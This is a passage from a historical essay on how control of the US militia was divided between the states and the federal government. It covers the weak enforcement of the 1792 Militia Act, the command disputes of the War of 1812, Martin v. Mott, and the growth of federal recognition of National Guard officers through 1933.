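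States could still fine men under their own militia laws. But Congress had avoided deciding whether it could itself punish a man for missing drill at home, a question left open since 1787.

### What the returns revealed

Congress relied on reports instead of punishment. Each brigade's inspector had to attend its regimental and battalion musters, examine the weapons, see that officers used the prescribed drill, and report at least once a year to the state's adjutant general. The adjutant general, a new post that every state had to fill, compiled these reports into a return for the governor and sent a duplicate to the president.

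Many states did not send a militia return. In a *Special Message* of January 1803, Jefferson gave the House the returns he had and said they covered "but a small proportion of the whole". He had already sent a circular letter asking all the states to report. In another *Special Message*, of April 1806, he said that some returns were out of date and that the federal government had no record of any from Maryland or Delaware. Two states had never reported when Jefferson wrote to Congress in February 1807. By his message of March 1808, sixteen years after the Act, only Delaware's return was missing.

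Maryland's legislature knew about the federal Act, because it had recited it in the preamble to the state's own militia statute, Maryland State Archives' *An Act to regulate and discipline the militia of this state*. Ignorance of the law therefore does not explain Maryland's silence. Getting every brigade to count its muskets took more work than copying a federal rule into state law, and nobody in the federal government could make a state do it. The improvement between 1803 and 1808 suggests that repeated requests had some effect. However, even a complete return counted only men and weapons, so it could not show whether the men knew how to form a line under fire.

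Federal officials knew early on that the law was not working. In December 1794, after looking at the laws of Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Maryland and North Carolina, Knox reported on the difficulties of carrying out the Act in *Establishment of a uniform militia*. That month a House committee under William Branch Giles of Virginia concluded, in *Report on the Militia of the United States*, that the militia lacked an adequate source of arms and that Congress should amend the Act. The contents list of *Military Affairs*, a collection of official papers, includes about a dozen reports on reforming or reorganizing the militia between 1794 and 1818. In March 1810, one committee advised against any change.

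From 1808 Congress set aside $200,000 a year to arm the militia, roughly half of what Knox had wanted for his camps. The money bought muskets, and the states still had to pay for any training.

### The militia in the field

The militia's first large federal call-up went better than one might expect from the returns. In 1794 Washington summoned men from several states against the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt in western Pennsylvania over a tax on spirits. According to *Militias and Militia Service*, more than 12,900 responded and the rebellion collapsed. Resistance to the call was widespread, with riots in Philadelphia, and local militiamen fought on the rebels' side, as others had in Shays's Rebellion. The force was so large that it hardly had to fight, so the campaign did not test its drill.

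On 13 October 1812, early in the War of 1812, American troops crossed the Niagara River into Canada and took the heights above the village of Queenston. Their commander, Stephen Van Rensselaer, was a general of the New York militia. Alexander Smyth, a brigadier general of the regular army stationed nearby, was unwilling to serve under him and kept his troops out of the attack. When Van Rensselaer went back for reinforcements, most of the militiamen still on the New York bank refused to cross, many saying that the law did not oblige them to serve outside the country. The British retook the heights and captured more than 900 Americans.

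Poor drill was only part of the trouble at Queenston. The men who stayed behind had a respectable legal argument, since invading Canada did not obviously fit any of the three purposes for which Congress may call out the militia. The quarrel between the generals is better evidence against split command. One held his commission from New York and the other from the president, and they did not cooperate despite the drill manual and the 1792 Act's rules on rank.

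On 24 August 1814, about 6,000 Americans, most of them militiamen from Maryland and the District of Columbia, faced a smaller force of British regulars at Bladensburg, Maryland, on the road to Washington. Some of the Americans had arrived only that day. Much of their line broke and ran, though a few hundred sailors and marines held out longer. The British burned the Capitol that night. Federal decisions also contributed to the defeat. The War Department did not call out most of the men until the British were close, and William Winder, the regular officer in command, placed his lines too far apart to support each other.

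Less than three weeks later, militiamen from Baltimore, some of whom had been at Bladensburg, delayed the same British army outside their city and then held the city's earthworks. Militia could evidently fight well from a prepared position close to home, with time to get ready. Steuben's manual was supposed to teach them to maneuver in the open against professionals, but few companies had practiced this enough. Meanwhile, some New England governors had declined to send their militias into federal service.

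### From general musters to volunteer companies

After the war, states exempted more and more men from training and eventually stopped enrolling most of those who were eligible, according to the Heritage Foundation, which draws on the historian John Mahon and the legal scholar Frederick Wiener. The 1792 Act allowed states to exempt men but not to stop enrolling them, and the federal government did not act against the states that stopped. In 1820 Congress replaced Steuben's drill manual with the system the regular army was using, though fewer and fewer militiamen were learning either. Massachusetts ended compulsory drill in 1840, and several other states did the same over the following decade.

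Volunteer companies, which were private clubs as much as military units, replaced the general muster. Members bought their own uniforms, usually elected their own officers, and obtained a state charter that made the company part of the official militia. The 1792 Act let existing independent companies keep their privileges and provided for artillery and cavalry companies made up of volunteers, uniformed at their own expense. Congress meant the volunteers to supplement the infantry and limited them to one-eleventh of its number, but by the 1840s, in many states, they were the only militia that still drilled.

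This also changed what state appointment meant. A governor who signed the commission of a captain whose friends had elected him had not chosen the captain, although he was exercising the power that Alexander Hamilton had thought would give the states a preponderating influence.

### Did divided control cause the decay?

The Heritage Foundation argues that the compromise of 1787, by splitting control of the militia, created problems of political accountability that left much of it untrained over the next century. This is plausible, because Congress could write a manual and leave the states the unpopular job of making men attend, and a state could blame the condition of its militia on a federal law that provided no money. Riker (1987), in *The Decline and Rise of the Militia*, notes that the framers divided no other function so specifically, so there is little else in the Constitution to compare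 it with.

However, militias that answered to a single government lasted no better, which suggests that the split was not the main cause. The militias of England, of the colonies and of the states under the Articles of Confederation had all neglected drill. The closest comparison is the District of Columbia, where Congress wrote the militia law and the president appointed the officers. When Colonel Charles Stone took charge of organizing the District's volunteers in January 1861, he found a handful of volunteer companies and no working general militia. Kohn, whom Barker quotes, describes the 1792 Act as a blow to "an already dying militia system".

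The split may still have made matters worse. Opponents of federal fines, federal inspectors and presidential control over unit structure all appealed to the states' share of power, and Congress gave way on each. Nobody could have made those arguments about a wholly federal militia, though we know less about how much they mattered to the members who used them. In February 1792 Nathaniel Niles of Vermont argued that arming the militia also belonged to the states, and moved to strike out the requirement that men arm themselves. The House voted him down. It had accepted the constitutional objection when that reduced federal supervision, but not when it might have meant paying for muskets. A few votes can't prove a motive, but these are consistent with Congress wanting a militia law without its costs.

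Congress's refusal to pay or punish explains more. Congress plainly had the power to buy weapons, and it could probably have set a minimum number of musters as part of the discipline it prescribed, but in 1792 it did neither. This doesn't explain, though, why elected politicians were so reluctant.

The rules went unenforced partly because people disliked drill. Thomas Hartley of Pennsylvania told the House in 1790 that frequent musters would harm the manners of the young. Knox expected people to call his plan "an intolerable hardship". The strongest evidence comes from the states, because a legislature could fine absentees under its own laws without the doubts that surrounded a federal fine. Massachusetts had that power but chose to give up compulsory drill, because its legislators answered to the men who would have had to turn out.

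Militia duty was harder to justify when danger was distant, as it had been in the colonies once the early settlements were secure. Kentucky, which had a frontier to worry about, urged Congress to provide for an efficient militia in March 1812, three months before the War of 1812 began. After 1815, when no foreign army threatened most of the country, the general musters faded.

Yet danger did not help the militia when the government could meet it in another way. After St. Clair's defeat, Congress enlarged the regular army and passed a weak militia law in the same session. Mason had warned in 1788 that Congress would neglect the militia in favor of a standing army, and he was largely right about the result. He also suspected a deliberate motive, which is more doubtful, because the administration had asked for a much stronger militia and Congress refused partly from fear of a powerful central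 government.

On this evidence, divided control was at most a contributing cause. Neither level of government was willing to make most of the adult male population train in peacetime, and divided control gave each a respectable reason to leave the task to the other. After the Dick Act of 1903, Congress got state units to accept federal standards by paying those that met them, while the states still appointed the officers. But the men in those units were volunteers, far fewer and more willing than those Knox had hoped to train.

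## Who commands a state's militia in a national war, 1812 to 1827

Congress declared war on Britain on 18 June 1812. Within seven weeks, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut had refused to hand over militia companies that the federal government wanted for coastal defense, and Rhode Island's governor soon reserved a right to do the same. In 1788, Hamilton and Madison had presented state control of the militia as a safeguard against federal oppression. States were now using that control to obstruct the war effort under President Madison.

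The governors claimed that, before releasing any men, a governor could judge whether there was an invasion, an insurrection or a breakdown of law. They also claimed that even in a real emergency, no regular army officer could command militia. The Supreme Court rejected the first claim in 1827, but no court ever clearly ruled on the second.

### The requests and the refusals

In April 1812 Congress authorized the president to have the states organize 100,000 militiamen and hold them ready to march. Massachusetts had to supply 10,000. Its governor, Elbridge Gerry, had complained in 1787 that the Constitution was making the states drill-sergeants, but he ordered his officers to select the men. By the time the war began, Caleb Strong, who disliked it, had replaced him.

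On 22 June Henry Dearborn, the regular army general in charge of the New England coast, asked Strong for 41 companies. Twelve were for Boston, eight for Rhode Island and the rest for smaller harbors as far as Passamaquoddy, on Maine's border with British New Brunswick. Maine was still part of Massachusetts. Dearborn asked Connecticut for five companies, four of which would serve under the regular officer commanding Fort Trumbull, near New London.

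Connecticut answered on 2 July, in a letter reprinted in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Report of the Committee on Military Affairs* (1815). Nobody had told the governor, Roger Griswold, that the country faced invasion or insurrection, so he held that he still commanded his militia. He also objected to the arrangement at Fort Trumbull. Connecticut had formed its share of the 100,000 into a complete division with all its officers, but Dearborn was asking for separate companies to put under a federal commander. If that was lawful, Griswold argued, the government could also take privates from their captains and put them in the army, leaving militia officers with nobody to command.

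Before refusing, Strong ordered the militia to be ready, and to march without waiting for him if an enemy landed. On 21 July the secretary of war, William Eustis, wrote that the danger of invasion "increases". In *Speech of His Excellency Governor Strong*, Strong told the legislature that this wording was "peculiarly guarded", because Eustis was comparing the danger with that of mid-June, before the war. Eustis had also explained that using the militia would let regular troops leave for the northern frontier. Strong doubted that the government would send soldiers away from a coast it expected the British to attack.

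Strong's best argument was that Congress should not be able to call out the militia just by declaring war. The Constitution lets Congress provide for calling out the militia in emergencies, which Strong took to mean events the government could not foresee or prevent. Dearborn seemed to think that a declaration of war was enough, but Congress itself declares war, so on that view it could give itself the whole militia whenever it liked. The law of April 1812 limited service to six months, but Strong thought that if Congress could hold men for six months because of a war, it could equally hold them for six years.

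Strong refused Dearborn's request on 5 August, except for three companies that he sent to Eastport and Robbinston, on the Passamaquoddy border, where residents feared raids by "lawless people". He placed the companies in federal service and told their major to expect orders from the president. Strong was therefore willing to supply men where he himself saw a danger.

Rhode Island's governor, William Jones, reported on 22 August that his state's 500 men were organized and would act when, "in my opinion", one of the constitutional emergencies existed.

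Madison called the refusals by Massachusetts and Connecticut "novel and unfortunate" in his *Fourth Annual Message to Congress*. If governors could block a militia call even in a declared war, he said, the states were "not one nation for the purpose most of all requiring it". The country would have to depend on a large permanent army, which the militia was supposed to make unnecessary. He had made nearly the same argument at the Constitutional Convention.

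### The Massachusetts justices

Before refusing, Strong had asked his state's highest court, in *Governor Caleb Strong to Justices of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts*, whether governors had the right to determine that an emergency existed, and whether anyone but a militia officer or the president could lawfully command militia in federal service. Only three justices, Theophilus Parsons, Samuel Sewall and Isaac Parker, replied, as the others lived too far away to consult in time. They gave an advisory opinion, written at the governor's request without a lawsuit in which the federal government could argue its side.

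The justices concluded that the governors must decide whether an emergency requires calling out the militia. The Constitution lets Congress call out the militia for three purposes, but it does not name anyone to decide whether the need has arisen. The justices reasoned that a power the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor forbids to the states belongs to the states, and that the governors held this one because they commanded the militia. Otherwise, they argued, the president could take every state's militia by announcing an emergency, which would amount to "a military consolidation of the states". The justices expected no trouble from their rule, because an invasion is easy to recognize and the public interest would make governors respond promptly.

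The early constitutional commentator William Rawle explained that this meant a governor who thought there was no war, insurrection or invasion did not have to obey, whatever Congress declared or the president did. By August 1812, two months had passed since Congress declared war.

The justices' argument about command was more careful. They said the president commands the army through officers he has commissioned, and could likewise command the militia through its own officers, whom the states appoint. They found no clause authorizing an army officer to command militia or a militia officer to command the army. They accepted that Congress could govern militiamen in federal service. But if that power let Congress put them under anyone the president chose, it would "render nugatory the provision" for state appointment of officers, since a federal officer could then direct everything a state's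 chosen colonels and generals did.

This conclusion left open who would command when militia and regulars fought side by side and the president was not there. The justices thought the Constitution had not provided for the case. They suggested that the senior officer of either force might command, or that the two forces might act "in concert as allied forces", but they left the question to others.

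### What happened on the coast

The refusals did little visible harm in the first year. In August 1812 Strong pointed out that the governor of Nova Scotia had forbidden raids on American territory, and he was right that no invasion was coming that summer.

In June 1813 British warships threatened an American squadron at New London. John Cotton Smith, by then governor of Connecticut, assembled about 1,500 militiamen at the request of the squadron's commander, Commodore Stephen Decatur. The British approached, fired a few shots at the guards and withdrew. Smith admitted he did not know whether his militia had discouraged them. State and federal forces could evidently cooperate when a governor agreed about the danger and his own officers kept command of the militia.

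The war in Europe paused in 1814, which freed British forces for America. When Dearborn asked for about 1,100 men that July, Strong supplied them and put them under Dearborn's command. In September the British took Castine, in Maine. Strong had assured Eustis in 1812 that Castine had enough militia to defend itself, and Dearborn had wanted to station three companies there. Three companies probably would not have stopped what Dearborn described as a "formidable naval and land force", but Strong had overestimated the local militia.

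Strong now called out a much larger force, but he put it under a Massachusetts general. He told the War Department that "objections and inconveniences" had arisen from the July arrangement, and asked whether the United States would repay the state's costs. James Monroe, the new secretary of war, replied that the federal government would pay for troops whom Dearborn had requested or accepted and now commanded. The state would have to pay for troops it had called out on its own authority and kept under its own command, at least until someone with the authority decided otherwise.

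### A brigade changes hands at New London

The clearest case of state-appointed officers blocking federal command came from Connecticut that same month, after the state had at first appeared to cooperate. In July 1814 the War Department asked Connecticut to hold 3,000 militiamen ready. Smith agreed, but he treated the request as an invitation and wrote in his general order that the men would repel invasions under orders from their commander in chief, meaning himself. In August Thomas Cushing, the regular army brigadier general commanding the district, asked for up to 1,700 of them. Smith sent a brigade under Brigadier General Lusk of the Connecticut militia and told Lusk to follow Cushing's instructions until a militia major general named Taylor arrived.

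Under the articles of war, a regular officer outranked a militia officer of the same grade, but a militia officer of higher grade outranked the regular. Cushing, a regular brigadier, could therefore command Lusk, but if Taylor, a militia major general, entered federal service, he would command Cushing. A state appointee would then run the federal defense of the district. Cushing answered that army rules let a brigadier command up to 2,000 men, and that he had asked for too few to justify a major general. Smith thought it absurd for a brigadier with no troops of his own in the field to insist on commanding two brigades of militia.

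Smith sent Taylor anyway. On 11 September Taylor ordered Lusk to stop calling at Cushing's office and to obey only orders issued under the state's authority. When Lusk's usual report did not arrive, Cushing sent for him, warned him of the consequences, and then demanded a written explanation. Lusk asked for a little time to decide. On 12 September he replied by copying out his orders from Smith and Taylor, and said Cushing could infer from them the only answer Lusk had "the power to make".

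Cushing then told the War Department that he could not usefully call out militia. Once the men assemble, he said, "they will be taken from me by state authorities". He cut off the brigade's federal supplies. Smith had Connecticut's commissary feed the men instead, and they stayed in place under Taylor's command.

Randolph had predicted in 1788 that militia officers would be attached to the states that appointed them, and Lusk did side with his state after about a month under a federal general. Nothing in Lusk's letter suggests that he acted out of gratitude for his commission. He had two sets of orders and followed those of the state, which had appointed him, reserved command in writing and placed a superior officer on the spot. His obedience to Smith didn't protect anyone from oppression, since Cushing was trying to defend Connecticut's own coast from the British. Attachment to a state might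 have stopped a federal tyrant, but in this case it kept an ordinary general from knowing which troops he had.

### Monroe's reply

In January 1815 the Senate Committee on Military Affairs asked Monroe about these disputes. He answered both claims in February in *James Monroe to Chairman of Senate Military Committee*.

Monroe argued that Congress's power to call out the militia in an emergency was "unconditional". If it depended on governors, he reasoned, any of them could defeat it by denying that the emergency existed, and the federal government would then have to use standing armies for everything. He also pointed out that Washington had called out the militia against the Whiskey Rebellion without first asking Pennsylvania's governor to agree that there was an insurrection. A federal law of 1795 let the president send orders directly to militia officers without consulting governors, and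 it covered "imminent danger" of invasion as well as invasion itself.

Monroe's answer to Strong's point about self-made emergencies is weaker. He read the power to repel invasions as one example of a broader power to use the militia to "prosecute the war with effect". That comes close to saying the militia is available for any war, which would make the three listed purposes pointless. He did not need so broad a claim, because the United States was at war with an enemy that had a large navy, and the president could reasonably call that an imminent danger to the coast, whoever had declared the war.

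Monroe was more convincing on command. Once militiamen enter federal service, he wrote, "all State authority over them ceases", and together with the regulars they form "one national force". The same clause makes the president commander in chief of the army, the navy and the militia, so if it required him to command the militia in person, it would also require him to command the army and navy in person, which nobody believed. Having allied forces act in concert suited independent countries fighting a common enemy, but a single government should not lose its chain of command whenever the president left the field.

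He also said that militia officers' rights were secure as long as each kept his own command, "a Major-General over his division, a Brigadier over his brigade", and so on down. He conceded that it would be improper to replace them with regulars, or to create many small separate commands for that purpose. This partly answered Connecticut's 1812 complaint about loose companies.

Monroe had already shown that he did not object to officers simply because they came from the states. In 1814 Madison put Governor Daniel Tompkins of New York in command of a federal military district that included part of New Jersey. When New Jersey's governor questioned this, Monroe explained that Tompkins served in "his military character only" and answered to the president. Monroe usually preferred not to give governors such commands, because local feeling might lead them to exaggerate a danger and call out too many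 men at federal expense.

The Senate Committee on Military Affairs gave the administration its "decided approbation". It said that accepting the states' claims would weaken the government and end in disunion. The war was over by then, so the committee proposed no law. It published the letters because it feared that silence would let the states repeat their claims in the next war.

Justice Joseph Story of the Supreme Court later took the same side in his *Commentaries on the Constitution*. If the Massachusetts justices were right, he wrote, there would be "very great embarrassments" whenever militia and regular troops served together. Such difficulties had already arisen at New London.

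### What survives of the justices' argument

Leider thinks Monroe was right about the original meaning of the Constitution. A governor's veto would have brought back the Confederation's problem of states that did not supply men. The text also supports this reading, because Article IV makes the federal government wait for a state's request before protecting it against "domestic Violence", and clause 15 has no such condition. Madison had also warned the Virginia convention in 1788 against letting states refuse a call.

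These reasons are stronger against the governors' claim about emergencies than against their claim about command. A state may be obliged to send its men and still have an interest in who leads them. The strongest point about command is Monroe's comparison with the army and navy. It shows that the president may delegate command, but not that he may delegate it to anyone he chooses, which the justices denied.

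The justices were also right that Monroe's rule reduces the value of state appointment. The Convention had refused to let the federal government appoint militia generals. Under Monroe's rule, a president could get much of the same effect in wartime without appointing any militia officers, either by placing a regular general above the state's generals or by calling for too few men to need a state major general, as Cushing did. The size of the federal call decided whose general was in charge, since Monroe said that if the government had called out all 3,000 Connecticut men, a militia major general would properly have commanded both them and Cushing.

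But "nugatory" was an exaggeration. A state-appointed colonel under a federal general still led his own regiment, knew his men and owed his commission to someone other than the president. He could still hesitate over an unlawful order. He did lose the legal right to treat his governor as his superior while in federal service.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Commander of Militia* traces the dispute to two views of the militia. The justices saw it as a set of state forces that could be allied with the army but not merged with it, while Madison's administration held that it became part of the national forces once it was called up. The essay concludes that these questions "have never been firmly settled" because later governments found ways around them.

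### Houston v. Moore and Martin v. Mott

After the War of 1812, the Supreme Court decided two cases about militiamen who had failed to report for duty. In *Houston v. Moore* (1820), Houston, a Pennsylvania militiaman, had not reported when the president called for men in 1814. A state court-martial fined him under a Pennsylvania law that set the same penalties as the federal act of 1795. When Moore seized his property to collect the fine, Houston sued, arguing that only the federal government could punish him.

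The Court upheld the fine. A militiaman entered federal service when he reached the place of assembly, and Houston had never arrived. Until then Pennsylvania could try him, because Congress had not reserved such cases for federal courts-martial. Story dissented because he thought that once Congress had fixed both the offense and the court, a state could not add its own.

*Houston* largely confirmed what the Federalists told Patrick Henry in 1788, that the states would keep a concurrent power over their militias. According to the passage that Leider quotes, the states' power to legislate survived the Constitution but was "subordinate nevertheless to the paramount law of the general government". A state could help enforce a federal call or fill gaps in federal law, but it could not contradict federal law. The case did not help governors who wanted to resist a federal call, because it concerned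 Pennsylvania's punishment of a man for ignoring the president.

*Martin v. Mott* (1827) dealt with the governors' claim about emergencies, although no governor was a party. Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, had refused to report in August 1814. The pleadings reproduced in Ruhr University Bochum's *Martin v. Mott* show that Governor Tompkins had called him out at the president's request. A court-martial fined Mott. He sued when Martin, a deputy federal marshal, took his goods to pay the fine, arguing, among other things, that nobody had shown that an emergency existed.

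Story wrote the opinion for a unanimous Court. Congress had given the president the power to call out the militia when there was an invasion or imminent danger of one. Story held that the president alone decided whether that condition was met, and that the president's decision bound everyone else. He reasoned that a military call needs quick obedience and would fail if every officer and private could first demand proof of the danger, especially as the proof might be secret. If a president abused the power, the remedies were elections and the vigilance of Congress.

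This ruling settled the question of emergencies against the Massachusetts justices, since a governor is as much bound as a private. It also partly answered the old question about punishment. Mott had never entered federal service, so he was not under the articles of war, but the Court held that a federal court-martial could still fine him for refusing the call. The ruling left open whether Congress could have a man punished for missing an ordinary drill at home.

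*Martin* involved a president acting under a statute, during a declared war, while a foreign enemy was attacking the coast. The Court did not consider a call to enforce federal law inside an unwilling state, and judges have argued since 2025 over how far the ruling's deference to the president extends to such calls. The Court also did not need to decide who may command militia in the field, because Mott had never been under anyone's command. Leider notes that the dispute over command produced no statute or formal ruling.

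### Officers who decline to cooperate

The governors' legal position was therefore much weaker in 1827 than in 1812, but a president still needed officers to carry out his orders. The act of 1795 let him send orders directly to a militia colonel, but in 1812 Madison's government went through the governors, who could get a regiment to turn out. According to the record on Justia, the court-martial that fined Mott consisted of six New York militia officers in federal service. The system worked in New York because Tompkins and his officers wanted it to work. The 1795 act allowed only militia officers to sit on courts-martial of militiamen, so if Cushing had wanted to try Lusk, the obvious judges would have been other Connecticut-appointed officers.

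Federal service was meant to end this kind of leverage by putting every officer under the president. At New London the militia officers were formally under his command, but Lusk stopped obeying. Cushing imposed only one penalty, stopping the rations, and it failed because Connecticut could afford to feed its own men.

Governor Jones of Rhode Island claimed in 1812 that he would decide when his militia served. By September 1814 he was writing to Monroe that he was ready to call out his 500 men but had no tents or provisions for them, and too few muskets and cannon. His state had already sent an agent to Washington to ask for money, and had offered to raise a special corps for federal service. The growing British threat partly explains the change, but Jones also needed federal supplies, which left him in a poor position to argue about federal command.

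## How federal money and recognition reached the states' officers, 1861 to 1990

In 1861 a governor could make a man a colonel without asking anyone in Washington. Governors still appoint National Guard officers, but since 1933 officers have been able to stay in the Guard only while the federal government recognizes them as fit. Congress made this change without amending the Constitution, by paying Guardsmen, attaching conditions to the money, and eventually having each Guard officer hold a second commission in a federal reserve.

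### Governors' commissions in the Civil War

In April 1861 President Lincoln called 75,000 militiamen into federal service against the seceding Southern states. Several governors of slave states refused to send any, though *Martin v. Mott* had left them little legal ground to refuse. By law, the men who did come had to serve only three months. Congress therefore turned to volunteers, who under an act of July 1861 joined the federal army for up to three years, in regiments that the states raised.

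Governors commissioned the officers of these regiments up to colonel, and the president appointed the generals. The Articles of Confederation had divided appointments the same way. Volunteers were not militia, so the Constitution did not require Congress to let the states appoint their officers, but the War Department was far too small to recruit half a million men by itself.

Governors used the commissions as patronage. A lawyer or politician who could recruit enough men to fill a regiment often became its colonel, and many companies elected captains whom the governor then commissioned. When a regiment had lost most of its men, governors often preferred to raise a new one because it gave them a full set of commissions to hand out. General William Tecumseh Sherman complained of this in his memoirs and praised Wisconsin for sending its recruits to the old regiments instead.

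The act of July 1861 also let a federal general convene a board to examine any volunteer officer. If the board reported against the officer and the president approved, the officer lost his commission. The historian James McPherson writes in *Battle Cry of Freedom* (1988) that hundreds of officers left within months, some of them resigning to avoid a board, which suggests that many of the first appointments were poor. Governors also made good appointments. Ulysses Grant offered his services to the War Department but got no answer, and he returned to the army because the governor of Illinois made him a colonel.

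These boards judged officers already serving in a federal army in wartime. In 1933 Congress applied a similar procedure to Guard officers at home in peacetime.

### The war of 1898 and the Dick Act

After the Civil War, most states called their volunteer companies the National Guard. Leider notes that these units grew partly because governors wanted troops to control strikes.

When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, the president could not send these units to Cuba as militia, because militia could be called out to repel an invasion but not to invade another country. Guardsmen instead volunteered for a temporary federal army, often as whole companies, and governors again appointed the officers of the state regiments. The Heritage Foundation describes the Guardsmen's performance as poor and credits it with prompting President Theodore Roosevelt to seek reform. Weapons were a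 problem as well as officers. Many Guard regiments still carried single-shot rifles that fired black powder, whose smoke gave away their positions.

Representative Charles Dick of Ohio, also a Guard general, introduced a reform bill in 1902. A summary printed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *A Bill To promote the efficiency of the militia* (1902) contrasted the Guard's "indefinite and miscellaneous position" with the "homogeneous and efficient body" the bill would create. The resulting law, the U.S. Congress's *An Act To promote the efficiency of the militia* (1903), usually called the Dick Act, replaced the militia law of 1792 and gave the state Guards five years to match the army's organization, weapons and discipline.

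Congress had been giving the states money for arms since 1808 and had asked little in return. Under the Dick Act, a state that received federal arms had to make each company drill or practice shooting at least 24 times a year and spend at least five consecutive days marching or in camp. The states got modern magazine rifles free, but the federal government still owned them. Guardsmen in camp could also draw the same pay as regular soldiers if an officer chosen by the War Department had inspected the state's force and found it fit for the field.

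The Dick Act otherwise left governors with a good deal of control. A governor could excuse a company from the drills. The army could send instructors only if the governor asked for them, and had to recall them if he changed his mind. Guard units trained alongside regulars only at his request, but the regular commander of an army post kept command of the post and its troops even if visiting Guard officers outranked him.

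The text of the Dick Act contains no qualifications for Guard officers, although Leider says that it prescribed them. The Act created federal examinations for people who wanted commissions in a future volunteer army, but it expressly excluded Guard units whose officers a governor appointed. In 1903 the federal government was paying for better-trained companies while still accepting whichever captains the states appointed.

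### The problem of service abroad

The United States now had overseas possessions but only a small regular army. In *An Act To further amend the Act* (1908), Congress tried to make the Guard available for foreign service by providing that militiamen would serve "either within or without the territory of the United States". It also removed the Dick Act's nine-month limit on a federal call. In return, the Guard got up to $2 million a year in arms and supplies, and a promise that the president would call it out before raising any other volunteers. From January 1910 the Guard had to conform to the Regular Army, except where the secretary of war allowed otherwise in peacetime.

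The states still carried out the training, but a War Department report from about this time, which the National Guard has put online, noted that the militia was coming "to depend more and more on the Regular Establishment" (the regular army) for instruction and guidance.

In 1912 Attorney General George Wickersham concluded that the provision on foreign service could not have the effect Congress wanted. As Leider explains the opinion, the president could send militia abroad only for one of the three purposes in clause 15, such as repelling an invasion, and so could not use it as an occupying army. An ordinary statute could not add a fourth purpose. To send Guardsmen anywhere it liked, Congress would first have to make them soldiers of the army.

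### The National Defense Act of 1916

With the First World War under way in Europe, the National Defense Act (U.S. Congress, 1916) let governors keep their power to appoint militia officers but allowed the president to take those officers out of the militia. Whenever Congress authorized the use of more troops than the regular army had, for any purpose, the president could draft any or all Guardsmen, who from that day would "stand discharged from the militia". The president would then appoint the officers of their new units from among the members, and needed the Senate's consent only for generals.

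The Act also changed the Guard in peacetime. It doubled the minimum number of drills to 48 a year, each at least an hour and a half long, and tripled the time in camp to 15 days. Only the secretary of war could now excuse a company from these requirements. He had to assign regular officers to every state, whether or not the governor asked for them. The president could decide which kinds of units each state maintained, and a state needed his consent to disband a unit that had received federal pay under the Act.

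The Constitution leaves discipline to Congress, and the 1916 Act defined it as something that "includes training", although the states still carried out the training. The Act also provided courts-martial for Guardsmen not in federal service, with fines of up to $200 and jail for those who did not pay. This came close to Rufus King's broad reading of "disciplining" in 1787. Governors and the president could both convene the highest of these courts, but no sentence of dismissal took effect until the governor approved it.

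For the first time, Guardsmen received federal pay for drilling at home. A captain got $500 a year, a first lieutenant $240 and a second lieutenant $200. An enlisted man earned a quarter of a regular's starting pay if he attended all 48 drills, and a proportionate amount if he attended at least 24. The Guard could now address its attendance problem partly through federal wages, which Congress had never provided to the states in the 1790s.

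The pay came with conditions for officers. The federal government would recognize a new Guard officer only if he came from an eligible group, such as serving Guardsmen, former regular officers or graduates of military schools. He also had to swear to obey both the president and the governor, and to pass an examination of his "physical, moral, and professional fitness" before three officers chosen by the secretary of war. This was the beginning of federal recognition, the federal finding that a state-appointed officer meets federal standards.

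A board of three senior officers could find an officer unfit, but he still lost his place only if the governor, as the official with the power to appoint him, approved the finding. According to the Heritage Foundation, the states' duty to dismiss officers who lose federal recognition began in 1916, but the statutes show that it began in 1933.

The president could withhold all or part of the federal aid to a state that failed to comply with the Act. In its own history of the law, the National Guard credits the Act with closely integrating the Guard with the full-time forces.

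### The draft and the Supreme Court

The United States entered World War I in 1917 and drafted the Guard along with civilians. Some men who had refused to register argued that the draft reversed the Constitution's design by letting the federal government dominate the states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 5* (2024), the Supreme Court answered in the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918) that the Constitution gave Congress complete control over raising armies and deliberately denied that power to the states. One reason for adopting the Constitution had been that the government under the Articles of Confederation couldn't raise an army without the states.

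Although the defendants were not Guard officers complaining about lost state commissions, the ruling mattered to the Guard because it meant the limits in the Militia Clauses did not restrict Congress's power to raise armies. Leider objects that this makes the three purposes in clause 15 almost pointless, because Congress can avoid them by classifying militiamen as soldiers.

The draft also hurt the Guard by taking Guardsmen as individuals. Units lost much of their cohesion as the army dispersed their members. Because the 1916 Act had discharged these men from the militia, they did not automatically return to the Guard when they left the army, so a state that sent its regiments to war could have none afterwards.

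### Dual enlistment

Congress remedied this in 1933. U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend an Act* (1920) had counted the Guard as part of the army only "while in the service of the United States". U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend the National Defense Act of June 3, 1916* (1933) created a permanent reserve of the army called the National Guard of the United States, made up of the same people as the state Guards. Members have belonged to both ever since, a system known as dual enlistment.

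In peacetime, Guardsmen trained and served under their states. If Congress declared a national emergency and authorized the use of extra troops, the president could order whole units of the federal reserve to active duty. The army had to keep these units intact as far as practicable. Their members were excused from state duty only while on active duty, and the units returned to their states afterwards.

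Officers now needed two appointments. The governor appointed someone as a captain in the state's Guard, and the president appointed the same person as a captain in the reserve. The president also needed the Senate's consent to appoint generals. A state could still choose its generals, as the Convention had decided.

The Act's most important change was to how officers were removed. The secretary of war now appointed the board that judged a Guard officer's fitness, and the president, instead of the governor, approved its findings. An officer who lost federal recognition this way would "thereupon cease to be a member" of the state's Guard. The governor only provided the discharge certificate.

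The states did gain some influence over the rules. Committees of the army's General Staff would prepare policies for the Guard, and half their members had to be Guard officers from lists that the governors submitted. The president also had to choose the head of the National Guard Bureau, the War Department office for Guard affairs, from officers whom governors had recommended. State nominees now helped write the federal rules and federal boards helped decide who could remain a state officer, which partly reversed the division of 1787.

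| Law | Training | Officers | Federal use of the Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 24 drills and 5 consecutive days a year; the governor may excuse a company | The states choose them, with no federal test | Up to nine months, for the three constitutional purposes |
| 1908 | Conformity to the Regular Army from 1910 | No federal test | No fixed time limit; service abroad authorized, but the 1912 opinion confines it to the same three purposes |
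| 1916 | 48 drills and 15 days a year; only the secretary of war may excuse a company | Federal examination for new officers; the governor must approve removal for unfitness | The president may draft members into the army, which ends their militia membership |
| 1933 | The states train units under policies that Guard officers help to prepare | A second, federal commission; the president approves removal for unfitness | The president may order whole units to active duty as army reserves |

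### The case for a national reserve

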